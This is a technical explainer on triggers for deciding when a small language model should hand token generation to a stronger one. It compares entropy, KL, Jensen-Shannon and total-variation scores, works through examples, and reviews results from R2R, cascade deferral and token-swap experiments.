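# Entropy, KL divergence and random triggers for deciding when a small language model needs correction from a stronger one

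## The correction loop and the quantities it uses

Token-level collaboration uses a small language model and a stronger one to write text together. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The small model, which takes less compute to run, writes most of the text, and the strong model supplies a few tokens at places where the small model would probably go wrong. The hard part is finding those places while the small model is still writing.

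*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) took 7.6 million tokens that a 32-billion-parameter model had written in answer to 2,094 questions, and checked what a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have written at each one. The two models differed on only 11 percent of tokens. Many of these differences were trivial, such as "let's" against "let us", and those that changed the course of the reasoning made up just 4.9 percent of all tokens. Yet when the small model worked alone on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, it gave a different final answer on 45 percent of the questions, and its accuracy was lower by a factor of 4.8. A few bad tokens have such a large effect because every later token builds on them. The counts may understate how often the models differ once the small model's text has started to diverge from what the large one would write, because they come from text that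 the large model wrote.

If the strong model could be used only for that one token in twenty, most of its computation would be unnecessary. Fu and colleagues built a system on this idea that ran 2.8 times as fast as the strong model alone, with comparable accuracy.

### The loop

At each step, a language model takes the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting probabilities, which add up to 1, form the next-token distribution. The model then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

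The correction loop wraps a decision around this:

1. Run the small model on the text so far and read off its next-token distribution. If the decision involves comparing the two models, run the strong model on the same text too.
2. Reduce the distribution, or the pair of distributions, to a single number, the score.
3. Compare the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the strong model writes the next token (a takeover). Otherwise the small model writes it.
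5. Add the token to the text and return to step 1, with the small model in charge again, until the text ends.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use nearly this form in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, but also require the score to stand out from the scores just before it. Let p be the small model's next-token distribution and q the strong model's, and let g be 1 at a takeover and 0 elsewhere. The next token comes from q when g = 1 and from p when g = 0. The average of g over the whole text is the intervention rate, the share of tokens that the strong model wrote.

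Steps 2 and 3 together make up the trigger. An entropy trigger uses only p and fires when the small model spreads its probability widely. A divergence trigger compares p with q and fires when they are far apart, which requires running the strong model at every step to compute the score. A random trigger ignores the text and fires with a fixed probability. It is the natural control because strong-model tokens might help wherever they land, so a signal is worth using only if it beats random takeovers at the same intervention rate.

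The correction loop has many variants. In an early one, *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder* (2023), the large model takes over whenever the small model's highest token probability falls below a threshold. The large model can also go back and replace earlier tokens to which it assigns low probability. In *RelayLLM* (2026), the small model emits a special command in the middle of its text that specifies how many tokens the larger model should write, so the method uses no outside score.

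Step 4 assumes that the strong model's token is a good one for the small model to continue from. *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questions this. A strong model may skip an intermediate step that the small model needs to have written out, in which case the "correction" leaves the small model worse off than before. *FutureBridge* therefore trains a separate selector to pick, from both models' candidates, the token that best supports the small model's further reasoning. *Select to Think* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the strong model choose only among tokens the small model has proposed. It found that this restriction loses little, since at points of high divergence the top eight candidates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model contained the choice of a 32-billion-parameter model 95 percent of the time. In many cases, then, the small model has the right token among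 its candidates but ranks it too low.

### What people use it for

The obvious use is cheaper text generation. *PyroDash* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a company paper, reports a total cost of $1.78 instead of $49.36, at 54.55 percent accuracy, when the large model wrote 1.90 percent of the tokens. Its small model hands over the rest of an answer all at once, so the figure illustrates how much sparse use of a large model can save, but not what the one-token loop would cost.

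The same scores also appear in training. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes its own answers and a stronger "teacher" grades every token, so the correction changes the student's parameters rather than the text. Grading every token uses a lot of memory. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) kept half the tokens, choosing high-entropy ones more often. This gave better results than training on all tokens on every mathematics benchmark for two of the three teacher–student pairs, and mixed results for the third.

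Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, make the opposite choice with much the same quantities. When they fine-tune a model on a small set of worked solutions, they exclude the tokens with the highest entropy and those where the model has moved furthest from its starting version, because imitating these tokens would pull the model too far from what it already does well. A high score can therefore be a reason to correct a token or to leave it alone, depending on the purpose and on which two models the divergence compares.

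A third group of researchers runs the loop to find out what a weaker model lacks. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) paired a base model with a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, and let the trained version write a token only where the two distributions were far apart. On the 2024 AIME problems, replacing fewer than 4 percent of tokens raised the base model's accuracy from about 8 percent to about 25 percent, the trained version's own level. The team counted a replacement only when the trained version's token differed from the one the base model would have written, which happened about 38 times per answer. Shen and colleagues likewise traced most of the disagreement between a small base model and a much larger reasoning model to about 8 percent of tokens.

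### Entropy, cross-entropy and the divergences

The formulas below use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). The sums run over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy measures how spread out one distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. Xu and colleagues divide by that maximum to get a number between 0 and 1, so their values can't be compared directly with entropies in nats.

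Cross-entropy brings in the strong model:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

The term −log q(v) is the surprise of token v under the strong model. It is close to 0 when the strong model gives v a probability near 1, and large when that probability is near 0. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over the tokens the small model might write, weighted by the small model's probability for each. When *Big Little Decoder* checks earlier text, its rollback rule uses only the surprise of the token the small model actually wrote.

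Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, compares the two distributions token by token, and has two directions:

KL(small‖strong) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

KL(strong‖small) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

KL(small‖strong) and KL(strong‖small) are both 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. KL(small‖strong) grows large when the small model gives substantial probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the strong model. KL(strong‖small) grows large when the small model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the strong model. Xu and colleagues measure KL(small‖strong), while Ye and colleagues trigger on KL(strong‖small). The literature often labels the two directions "reverse" and "forward", but these labels depend on which model counts as the reference, so writing out the order is clearer. Shen and colleagues call KL(small‖strong) the reverse direction.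 Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, calls KL "forward" when the average is over the original model and the comparison is with a compressed copy.

KL has no upper limit. If q(v) is 0 for a token that p allows, KL(small‖strong) is infinite. This happens in practice, since many systems cut off the unlikely tail of a distribution before sampling from it. The Qwen Pilot Team gives this as one reason for preferring Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average m:

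JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m(v) = ½ [p(v) + q(v)]

It is symmetric, so the question of direction does not arise, and it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a handful of extreme tokens cannot dominate an average. The other symmetric and bounded measure is total variation:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

This runs from 0 to 1 and can be interpreted through speculative decoding, an older technique for speeding up a strong model without changing its output distribution. The small model drafts a token v, and the strong model accepts it with probability 1 if q(v) is at least p(v), and with probability q(v)/p(v) otherwise. The chance of drafting v and then accepting it is therefore the smaller of p(v) and q(v). Summing over the vocabulary gives an overall acceptance probability of exactly 1 − TV (Sharma, 2026, *TVP*). After a rejection, the strong model draws a replacement from the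 tokens to which the draft gave too little probability. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the combined output follows q exactly. The correction loop has no such guarantee, because it aims only to reach a good answer and doesn't try to reproduce the strong model's distribution.

Total variation is also a better guide than KL to how often two models would pick different tokens. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. That share tracked the square root of KL rather than KL itself, and the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts. The square root arises because a small shift of size ε in the logits changes total variation in proportion to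 ε but KL in proportion to ε². A compressed copy is usually much closer to its original than a small model is to a strong one, so it is unclear whether the ratio would stay near 1 in the correction loop.

Comparing full distributions over a large vocabulary at every token takes a lot of computation, but an approximation seems to change KL only slightly. Felicio used only the original model's 64 most probable tokens and grouped the rest together. KL over the full vocabulary was a median 1.003 times as large. Unlike entropy, all of these comparisons require the two models to share a vocabulary.

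### Why a cross-entropy trigger contains an entropy trigger

Cross-entropy and KL(small‖strong) look alike, and they differ by exactly the small model's entropy. To see this, write log q(v) as log p(v) − log [p(v)/q(v)] and substitute it into the definition of cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) + Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(small‖strong)

Since KL is never negative, cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy. A trigger that fires whenever cross-entropy exceeds, say, 2 nats will therefore fire at every position where the small model's entropy exceeds 2 nats, even where the strong model has the same distribution and nothing to correct.

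Shen and colleagues use cross-entropy as their main measure of disagreement between the two models. They report that the tokens with the highest disagreement overlap strongly with the tokens of highest entropy, and take this as a sign that the models disagree where the small one is uncertain. They may well be right, but some of the overlap is there by construction, because cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence. Comparing entropy with KL divergence alone would be a cleaner test.

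### Five positions, worked through

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how the quantities differ. Each row below gives the probabilities of tokens 1, 2 and 3, in that order, at one position in a text. The quantities are in nats, except total variation, which has no unit.

| Row | Small model | Strong model | Entropy of small | Cross-entropy | KL(small‖strong) | KL(strong‖small) | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
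|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 1.09 | 2.96 | 1.87 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| (d) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.11 | 3.88 | 3.77 | 4.36 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| (e) | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.08, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.38 | 2.36 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

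Suppose that in rows (c) and (d) token 2 is right and the other two lead to a wrong answer. In row (c) the small model is then uncertain and needs help, since sampling would pick a wrong token 70 percent of the time. In row (d) it makes a confident error, giving high probability to a wrong token. In row (e) tokens 1 and 2 are synonyms, like "let's" and "let us", and both lead to the same answer. In rows (a) and (b) the strong model offers nothing different from the small one.

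Row (c) can be used to check the definitions. Under the strong model, the surprises of the three tokens are 3.91, 0.03 and 4.61 nats. Weighting them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives a cross-entropy of 2.96 nats, and subtracting the entropy of 1.09 gives the KL divergence of 1.87.

With a threshold of 1 nat, an entropy trigger fires on (a) and (c). The uncertain model in (c) needs help, but the takeover in (a) is wasted. The trigger also misses (d), which has the same entropy as the harmless row (b). The waste in (a) can be hard to notice because, under sampling, two independent draws from that distribution differ 66 percent of the time. The takeover will therefore often count as an effective change even though it cannot improve the odds of a right answer.

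A trigger on KL(small‖strong) fires on (c), (d) and (e). It is right to fire on (c) and (d) and not on (a), but the takeover in (e) is unnecessary because the difference there is only between synonyms. Raising the threshold does not fix this, because (e) scores 1.98 and (c) only 1.87, so any threshold low enough to catch (c) also catches (e). Changing the divergence does not help either, since KL(strong‖small), Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation all rank (e) above (c), KL(strong‖small) by a wider margin. Speculative decoding, which has to match the strong model exactly, would reject the small model's draft in (e) 82 percent of the time.

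Cross-entropy at the same threshold fires on every row except (b), the same rows that the other two triggers catch between them. It does better when only two of the five positions can have a takeover. Entropy then selects (a) and (c), KL(small‖strong) selects (d) and (e), and cross-entropy selects (c) and (d), the two that need it. A random trigger would catch an average of 0.8 positions that need a takeover. This result is weak evidence for cross-entropy, because it ranks (c) above (e) only by adding the small model's entropy, which cannot exceed 1.10 nats in a three-token vocabulary. If both models spread their probability evenly over the same twenty interchangeable words, cross-entropy would be 3.00 nats and KL would be 0. That position would outrank (c), even though a takeover there would achieve nothing.

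KL is also sensitive to very small probabilities. If the strong model's probability for token 1 in row (d) of the table fell from 0.02 to 0.0001 and the difference went to token 2, KL(small‖strong) would rise from 3.77 to 8.96, but total variation would rise only from 0.96 to 0.98. In both cases the strong model gives very little probability to the small model's choice, so it is not obvious that the need for a correction has changed.

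Row (e) points to a limit of all these scores. If tokens 1 and 2 were "plus" and "minus" in the middle of a calculation instead of synonyms, but had the same probabilities, every number in the row would stay the same, even though the choice between them might now decide the answer. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the distributions, such as how the rest of the solution turns out when each token is kept.

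## Deciding which tokens need correction

Researchers define the need for correction in three ways, and a trigger can score well under one definition and badly under another. Under the loosest, a token needs correction whenever the two models prefer different tokens. A stricter definition also requires that the small model's token lead to a worse final answer. Under the strictest, the strong model must raise the chance of a right answer by enough to justify the handover.

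### Different preferences

The loosest definition is the easiest to apply because it requires one pass of each model over a text and no answer key. But it counts "let us" in place of "let's" as an error.

A token's probability can be a poor guide to whether the answer will be correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers with tokens they would almost never generate. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma4 model, the probability of the first token fell from 0.995 for the top-ranked candidate to about 0.0000003 for the twentieth, but the share of correct answers stayed nearly the same. The first token is probably an easy case because the whole answer is still to come, and an unlikely digit in the middle of a sum may reduce accuracy much more.

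### A worse final answer

The success probability at a point in a text is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there. Researchers estimate it by letting the model finish the text many times (each completion is a rollout) and counting the right answers. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) used the change in success probability across a single token to pick out "pivotal" tokens for training.

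In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 64 rollouts after each token and looked for drops in the success rate of more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. One such "cliff token" was a 7 that Llama-3.1-8B wrote while factorising 1,092, where the correct factor was 3. On grade-school problems that this model had got wrong, restarting just before the first cliff token gave the right answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent when restarting just after it.

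Cliff tokens need not look like mistakes. In one answer to a competition problem, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but neither token contained the arithmetic error. The probability then rose to 0.80 when the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting itself. Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff token, 32.4 percent still ended correctly, so some takeovers at cliffs would be unnecessary.

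However, a confident error causes almost no cliff when we compare the success probability before and after a token. The probability before the token is an average over all the tokens the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.99, that average already includes nearly all of the damage, so writing the token can lower the success probability by at most 0.01.

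Ko and colleagues report that 48 percent of the cliff tokens for Qwen3-8B are tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99. But the smallest drop that passes their test is 0.18, and a true drop that large is impossible at such a token if the rollouts sample in the same way as the original answer. Most of these cliffs are probably noise from testing so many positions with 64 rollouts each. For a trigger, the useful comparison is between the small model's token and the strong model's token at the same position.

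### A gain larger than the cost

The rule that accounts for the strong model's extra compute comes from work on cascades, in which a small model answers first and a rule decides whether to pass the question to a strong one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al., 2023) derives the best possible rule for two classifiers. For a question x, let a(x) be the chance that the small model is right and b(x) the chance that the strong model is right. Let c be the gain in accuracy that a handover must exceed to justify the extra compute. If c = 0.02, a hundred handovers are worth making if they yield more than two extra right answers.

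Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − a(x). Handing over has an expected loss of 1 − b(x) + c. Handing over is therefore better when

b(x) − a(x) > c

The choice for each question is separate, so making the better choice every time also minimises the total loss. The same rule gives the highest accuracy under a fixed budget of handovers, with c set higher for smaller budgets.

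The small model's uncertainty is at best an estimate of a(x), but the rule also depends on b(x). Jitkrittum and colleagues show that handing over the least confident questions is optimal only if ranking questions by a(x) gives the same order as ranking them by a(x) − b(x). The two orders match if the strong model is equally reliable on every question, but they can differ if the strong model is a specialist or if some questions have such noisy labels that neither model can beat chance.

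To apply the rule to tokens, let V(v) be the chance of a right final answer if token v comes next and the loop then carries on as usual. With p and q as before, the gain from a takeover is

G = Σ [q(v) − p(v)] V(v)

and the strong model should take over when G is greater than c. In the five-row table of the previous section, set V to 1 for tokens that lead to the right answer and 0 for the others. The gain is then 0.67 in row (c), 0.96 in row (d) and 0 in the other three. The small model's distribution is identical in rows (a) and (c), and again in rows (b) and (d). No score computed from that distribution alone, whether entropy or anything else, can tell the needed takeover from the useless one in either pair.

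The formula also implies that a correction can help only if the models diverge. Since V is always between 0 and 1, G is at most the sum of q(v) − p(v) over the tokens to which the strong model gives more probability than the small one, which is the total variation. A takeover is therefore never worthwhile where total variation is below c. High total variation doesn't guarantee a gain, since in row (e) it is 0.82 and the gain is 0.

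V is unknown while the text is being generated, so *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) replaces each model's chance of being right with its confidence. The strong model then takes over when its highest token probability exceeds the small model's by more than c. If quality is measured by log loss, the same substitution leads to a comparison of the two models' entropies. An entropy trigger drops the strong model from this comparison and uses only the small model's entropy.

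In the table, the rule based on highest probabilities triggers a correction in row (c) and correctly ignores (a), (b) and (e). It misses the confident error in (d), where the small model's highest probability is 0.98 and the strong model's is 0.97. The rule uses confidence as a substitute for accuracy, so it works only as well as the two match. Narasimhan and colleagues also define the problem at one fixed position and measure loss on the next token, so their rule doesn't account for a token's effect on the rest of the answer.

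How much is lost by ignoring the strong model? Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, worked this out for cascades that hand over whole questions. Averaged over all handover rates, the accuracy gained by using a confidence score instead of random choice is

A(1 − A)(AUROC_small − ½) − B(1 − B)(AUROC_strong − ½)

A and B are the two models' overall accuracies. AUROC_small is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen question the small model gets right above a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC_strong is the same for the strong model's answers.

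Suppose the small model is right on 50 percent of questions and the strong model on 80 percent, and AUROC_small is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the strong model's errors, the average gain is 7.5 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects difficulty that both models share, so that AUROC_strong is also 0.8, the average gain is only 2.7 points, even though the score detects the small model's errors equally well in both cases.

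The problem may be milder in practice. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that handover decisions were much less closely related to the strong model's errors than to the small model's, so how well a method detects the small model's errors strongly indicates how well the cascade works. Bouchard also tried scores trained directly on the difference in correctness between the two models. This is the right quantity to estimate, but training on it did not guarantee a good estimate. One of these scores, based on embeddings of the question and answer, gave the largest accuracy gain of nine scores on three of five benchmarks, but the smallest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

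Both results concern whole questions. Shared uncertainty could be a bigger problem for single tokens, because a sentence can often continue in several good ways, and both models will then spread their probability over several possible next tokens.

### How R2R labels tokens

Fu and colleagues needed millions of labelled tokens to train R2R's router, the small network that decides when to hand over. Their procedure approximates the outcome definition without running every answer to its end:

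1. The strong model answers each question by greedy decoding. This answer sets the path to follow.
2. The small model reads the answer in one parallel pass and predicts the next token at every position. Where the predictions match, the small model keeps the token.
3. At each mismatch, the strong model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence. The sentence that follows from its own token is already in the answer.
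4. A 72-billion-parameter verifier model reads both sentences, with the point of difference marked. If the difference changes the meaning, reasoning, logic or conclusion, the token counts as divergent and goes to the strong model. Otherwise it is a harmless difference, and the small model keeps it.

| Type of question | Tokens labelled | Models differ | Harmless | Divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
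| Mathematics | 2.9 million | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Code | 3.2 million | 10.3% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 1.4 million | 20.2% | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| All | 7.6 million | 10.8% | 5.9% | 4.9% |

On this count, a trigger that perfectly detected different preferences would spend more than half of its takeovers on harmless differences.

A version of the procedure that uses more compute guarantees an answer as good as the strong model's own. In this version, the strong model continues to the end of the answer and the verifier compares the quality of the complete answers. The proof is by induction. At the start, the strong model can finish the answer at its usual quality. Each new token preserves that ability, because either the strong model chose it or the verifier has confirmed that the strong model can finish equally well after it.

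Stopping at the end of the sentence gives up this guarantee but takes much less computation. Fu and colleagues used 448 GPU-hours, or about 0.2 per question. The rollouts in *Cliff Tokens* took 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 model-problem pairs, or about 2.5 per pair, even though none of those models had more than 8 billion parameters.

The labels can err in both directions. They can mark a harmless difference as divergent. The verifier's instructions use integration by parts and substitution as an example of a divergent pair, but both methods might solve the problem. The labels can also miss a harmful token, because the strong model writes both continuations, whereas in the correction loop the small model usually has to continue. A 32-billion-parameter model may recover from a token that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would not recover from.

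Fu and colleagues tested the labelling procedure on 17 AIME 2024 problems that the strong model had solved within 8,000 tokens. Following it solved 16 of them, apparently with the strong model writing about 3 percent of the tokens. (The paper attributes the 3 percent to the small model, which looks like a slip.) A router trained to hand over only divergent tokens reached 55 percent accuracy on AIME, while one trained to hand over all differences reached 40 percent and used the strong model slightly more. When the strong model can write only a limited number of tokens, divergent tokens therefore seem the better ones to hand over, though this doesn't prove that the other differences do no harm.

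### Swapping tokens between a base model and its trained versions

*Sparse but Critical* tests this more directly by changing tokens and checking how the final answers change. The Qwen2.5-32B base model stood in for the small model, and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and the stronger DAPO, stood in for the strong one. All three are the same size, so the experiment isolates the effect of training.

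Forward swaps put the trained version's tokens into the base model's text wherever the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold. Reverse swaps put the base model's tokens into the trained version's text under the same rule. The thresholds, set separately for each combination, ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. Accuracy is the average over 32 sampled answers per problem.

| Problems | Trained version | Direction | Tokens changed | Tokens changed per answer | All takeovers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
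|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 3.86% | 38 | 7.58% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 5% | 29 | 8.3% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 7.8% | 280 | 11.9% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 10.1% | 173 | 14.9% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 1.53% | 13 | 2.97% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 4.73% | 31 | 7.87% | 12.7% | under 4% |
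| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 6.47% | 230 | 9.18% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 9.89% | 181 | 14.19% | 32% | under 4.5% |

The headline percentages leave out takeovers that changed nothing. Counting them makes the intervention rate up to twice as high, as in the first row, where it rises from 3.86 to 7.58 percent. The larger number is the right one for comparing these results with other triggers.

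In both directions, a small share of tokens accounted for the whole difference in accuracy. With SimpleRL on AIME 2025, the mixture did slightly better than the trained version alone. Random swaps raised accuracy only slowly, so choosing positions by divergence also mattered.

The experiment provides less evidence about individual tokens. The team also limited the number of swaps per answer and let the original model finish alone after that, and accuracy changed smoothly as the limit rose. If every changed token contributed equally, each of the 38 in the first row would have added about 0.4 percentage points, and each of the 280 for DAPO about 0.1. But average accuracy could also rise smoothly if one or two tokens decided each answer and their positions varied between answers.

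### Whether local labels can capture effects that add up

R2R does not correct harmless differences. But when the Qwen Pilot Team examined the tokens swapped in its experiments, most of the base model's substitutes looked plausible to a human reader and were often interchangeable with the originals. These substitutes still led to wrong answers. A weaker model's inability to recover cannot fully explain this, because the trained version wrote most of the remaining text in the reverse swaps.

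The two findings may be compatible. To create its training labels, R2R tests one difference at a time, in text that the strong model wrote up to that point. The reverse swaps changed between 29 and 181 tokens in a single answer, so losses too small to notice individually could add up.

The swaps also mixed interchangeable tokens with ones that changed the reasoning, and the team did not measure their effects separately. In R2R's mathematics data, 42 percent of differences were divergent, meaning they changed the reasoning. At a similar share, about 12 of the 29 changes in the SimpleRL reverse swap on AIME 2024 would have been divergent, and those 12 might explain the whole collapse. The claim that interchangeable tokens cause the damage is therefore plausible but untested.

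R2R's check gives a rough limit on the harm. At the rate for mathematics, an 8,000-token answer contains about 320 differences classed as harmless. If each one lowered the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the procedure would lose around 30 points in total, or about five of the 17 problems, but it lost one. Smaller losses remain possible, because many of the answers were probably shorter than 8,000 tokens and 17 problems are very few.

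Following each token to the final answer would in principle catch these effects, but noise makes them hard to measure. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared plausible next tokens at positions where a 1.7-billion-parameter model was very uncertain, using 128 rollouts per token. The best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 points on average. Much of that gap could be chance. At a success rate of 50 percent, each estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the highest and lowest of five equally good candidates would differ by about 10 points from noise alone. Some of the differences seem real, because simple probes of the model's internal activations ranked the candidates better than chance.

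Detecting a 2-point difference between two tokens would take about 5,000 rollouts of each, and detecting a 0.4-point difference, the average contribution of a swap in the first row of the table, would take about 125,000. Sentence-level labels can find tokens that visibly change the reasoning, but single tokens with effects this small can't be found with these labels or with a practical number of rollouts.

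Groups of tokens are much easier to test than individual ones. One could repeat the reverse swaps using only the differences that R2R's verifier labels harmless. If accuracy held up, a trigger would not need to fire on these differences. If accuracy fell, some of them would need correction despite their labels, and firing on them should not always count as a mistake.

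## Triggering on the small model's own entropy

An entropy trigger takes little compute because it needs only the small model's distribution, but it can't detect confident errors. Its value depends on how often the small model is uncertain where it needs help, and on some measurement choices that papers often don't report.

### Measuring entropy

The entropy depends on whether it is computed before or after the generation software adjusts the model's distribution for sampling. The software usually divides the logits by a temperature, and a temperature below 1 moves probability towards the most likely tokens. It may also keep only the k most likely tokens (top-k), or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p), and then rescale the remaining probabilities. A temperature below 1, top-k and top-p each lower the entropy or leave it unchanged.

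Take a position where one token has a probability of 0.80, another has 0.10, and a hundred others have 0.001 each:

| Distribution used | Tokens left | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary, temperature 1 | 102 | 1.10 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 52 | 0.74 |
| Top 20 tokens | 20 | 0.50 |
| Full vocabulary, temperature 0.7 | 102 | 0.26 |
| Temperature 0.7, then top 20, then top-p of 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

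A threshold of 1 nat would cause a takeover only in the first row, although all five rows use the same small model and the same text.

The full distribution at temperature 1 is the best default for comparing results, because sampling settings don't affect it. The processed distribution can also be useful, because it gives the actual risk of the next draw. At temperature 0.7, the small model in this example would pick something other than its most likely token about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, however, the processed distribution contains only one token, so its entropy is always 0 and the trigger has to use the distribution from before the greedy selection step.

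Storing only the top logits saves memory and is often harmless. If the discarded tokens hold 1 percent of the probability in a vocabulary of 150,000, leaving them out lowers the computed entropy by at most 0.18 nats. That matters little for a threshold of 1 nat but could determine whether the entropy crosses a threshold of 0.1 nats.

The other main choice is whether to use the entropy of each token or an average over a step or a whole answer. Averages can hide the one token that matters. If a 50-token step has one token at 2 nats and the rest at 0.02, the average is 0.06. An average is also only available once the small model finishes the step, so a correction means rewriting it.

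Adding up the entropies instead gives long answers high scores whatever their quality. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that shorter answers were more likely to be right, and that length alone predicted correctness on the competition problems of MATH-500 with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93. Much of the predictive power of a total entropy score may therefore come from length.

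### Evidence that uncertain tokens are worth correcting

Fu and colleagues labelled 7.6 million tokens and found that the small model's mean entropy was 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens, the ones that changed the reasoning, as at all other tokens. Other measures of uncertainty showed a similar pattern. The association is strong, but the two models agreed on most of those other tokens, so the ratio doesn't measure how well entropy separates divergent tokens from harmless differences, which is the harder task.

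Divergent tokens are also rare, so even a good signal produces many false alarms. Suppose an entropy threshold catches half of the divergent tokens and 10 percent of the rest. Since divergent tokens make up 4.9 percent of the text, only about one in five takeovers would occur at a divergent token.

A more direct test is to change the text at high-entropy tokens and see whether the answers improve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, did this with a method called Minimal Test-Time Intervention, which uses no strong model. When the entropy over the full vocabulary exceeds a threshold, the same model makes a second prediction with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added to the end of the text. The method then scores each candidate token v as

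1.5 log P(v | text) − 0.5 log P(v | text + "OUTPUT ERROR")

The adjustment lowers the probability of tokens that become more likely after the added words, and the model picks from the adjusted distribution. The table shows each model's best result across five thresholds. The first two columns show the average of seven scores on science, general knowledge, mathematics and code with greedy decoding. The last two show AIME 2024 results with sampling.

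| Model | Average score | Tokens touched | AIME 2024 | Tokens touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 → 71.0 | 21.8% | 54.2 → 62.9 | 21.1% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 → 68.7 | 28.2% | 60.0 → 71.3 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 → 82.8 | 30.5% | 73.8 → 78.3 | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 → 85.3 | 32.8% | 78.3 → 81.7 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 → 89.7 | 13.1% | 79.6 → 84.6 | 25.7% |

All five models improved on both measures, but the gains are probably overstated. Picking the best of five thresholds after seeing the scores favours lucky results, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, which each model answered eight times. At the highest threshold, Ling-mini-2.0's AIME score rose by 5 points even though the method intervened on only about one token in 10,000, and some of that gain could easily be chance.

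The largest gain may also have come partly from interrupting repetition. About a third of DeepSeek-R1-7B's average improvement came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which greedy decoding had led the model to repeat itself, so almost any disturbance might have helped. Adding an irrelevant word such as "apple" instead of "OUTPUT ERROR" also improved results, though by less.

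Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared different places to intervene. On AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8 percent with no intervention and 73.3 percent with intervention at every token. Intervening only where entropy exceeded 1.5 raised the score to 78.3 percent, while intervening only at the remaining tokens lowered it to 71.7 percent. This favours high-entropy tokens, but they made up only about 2 percent of the text, while the remaining tokens made up about 98 percent. Intervening at a few tokens may work better than intervening at most of them, regardless of which few are chosen. A third version that intervened at a random 2 percent of tokens would have tested this.

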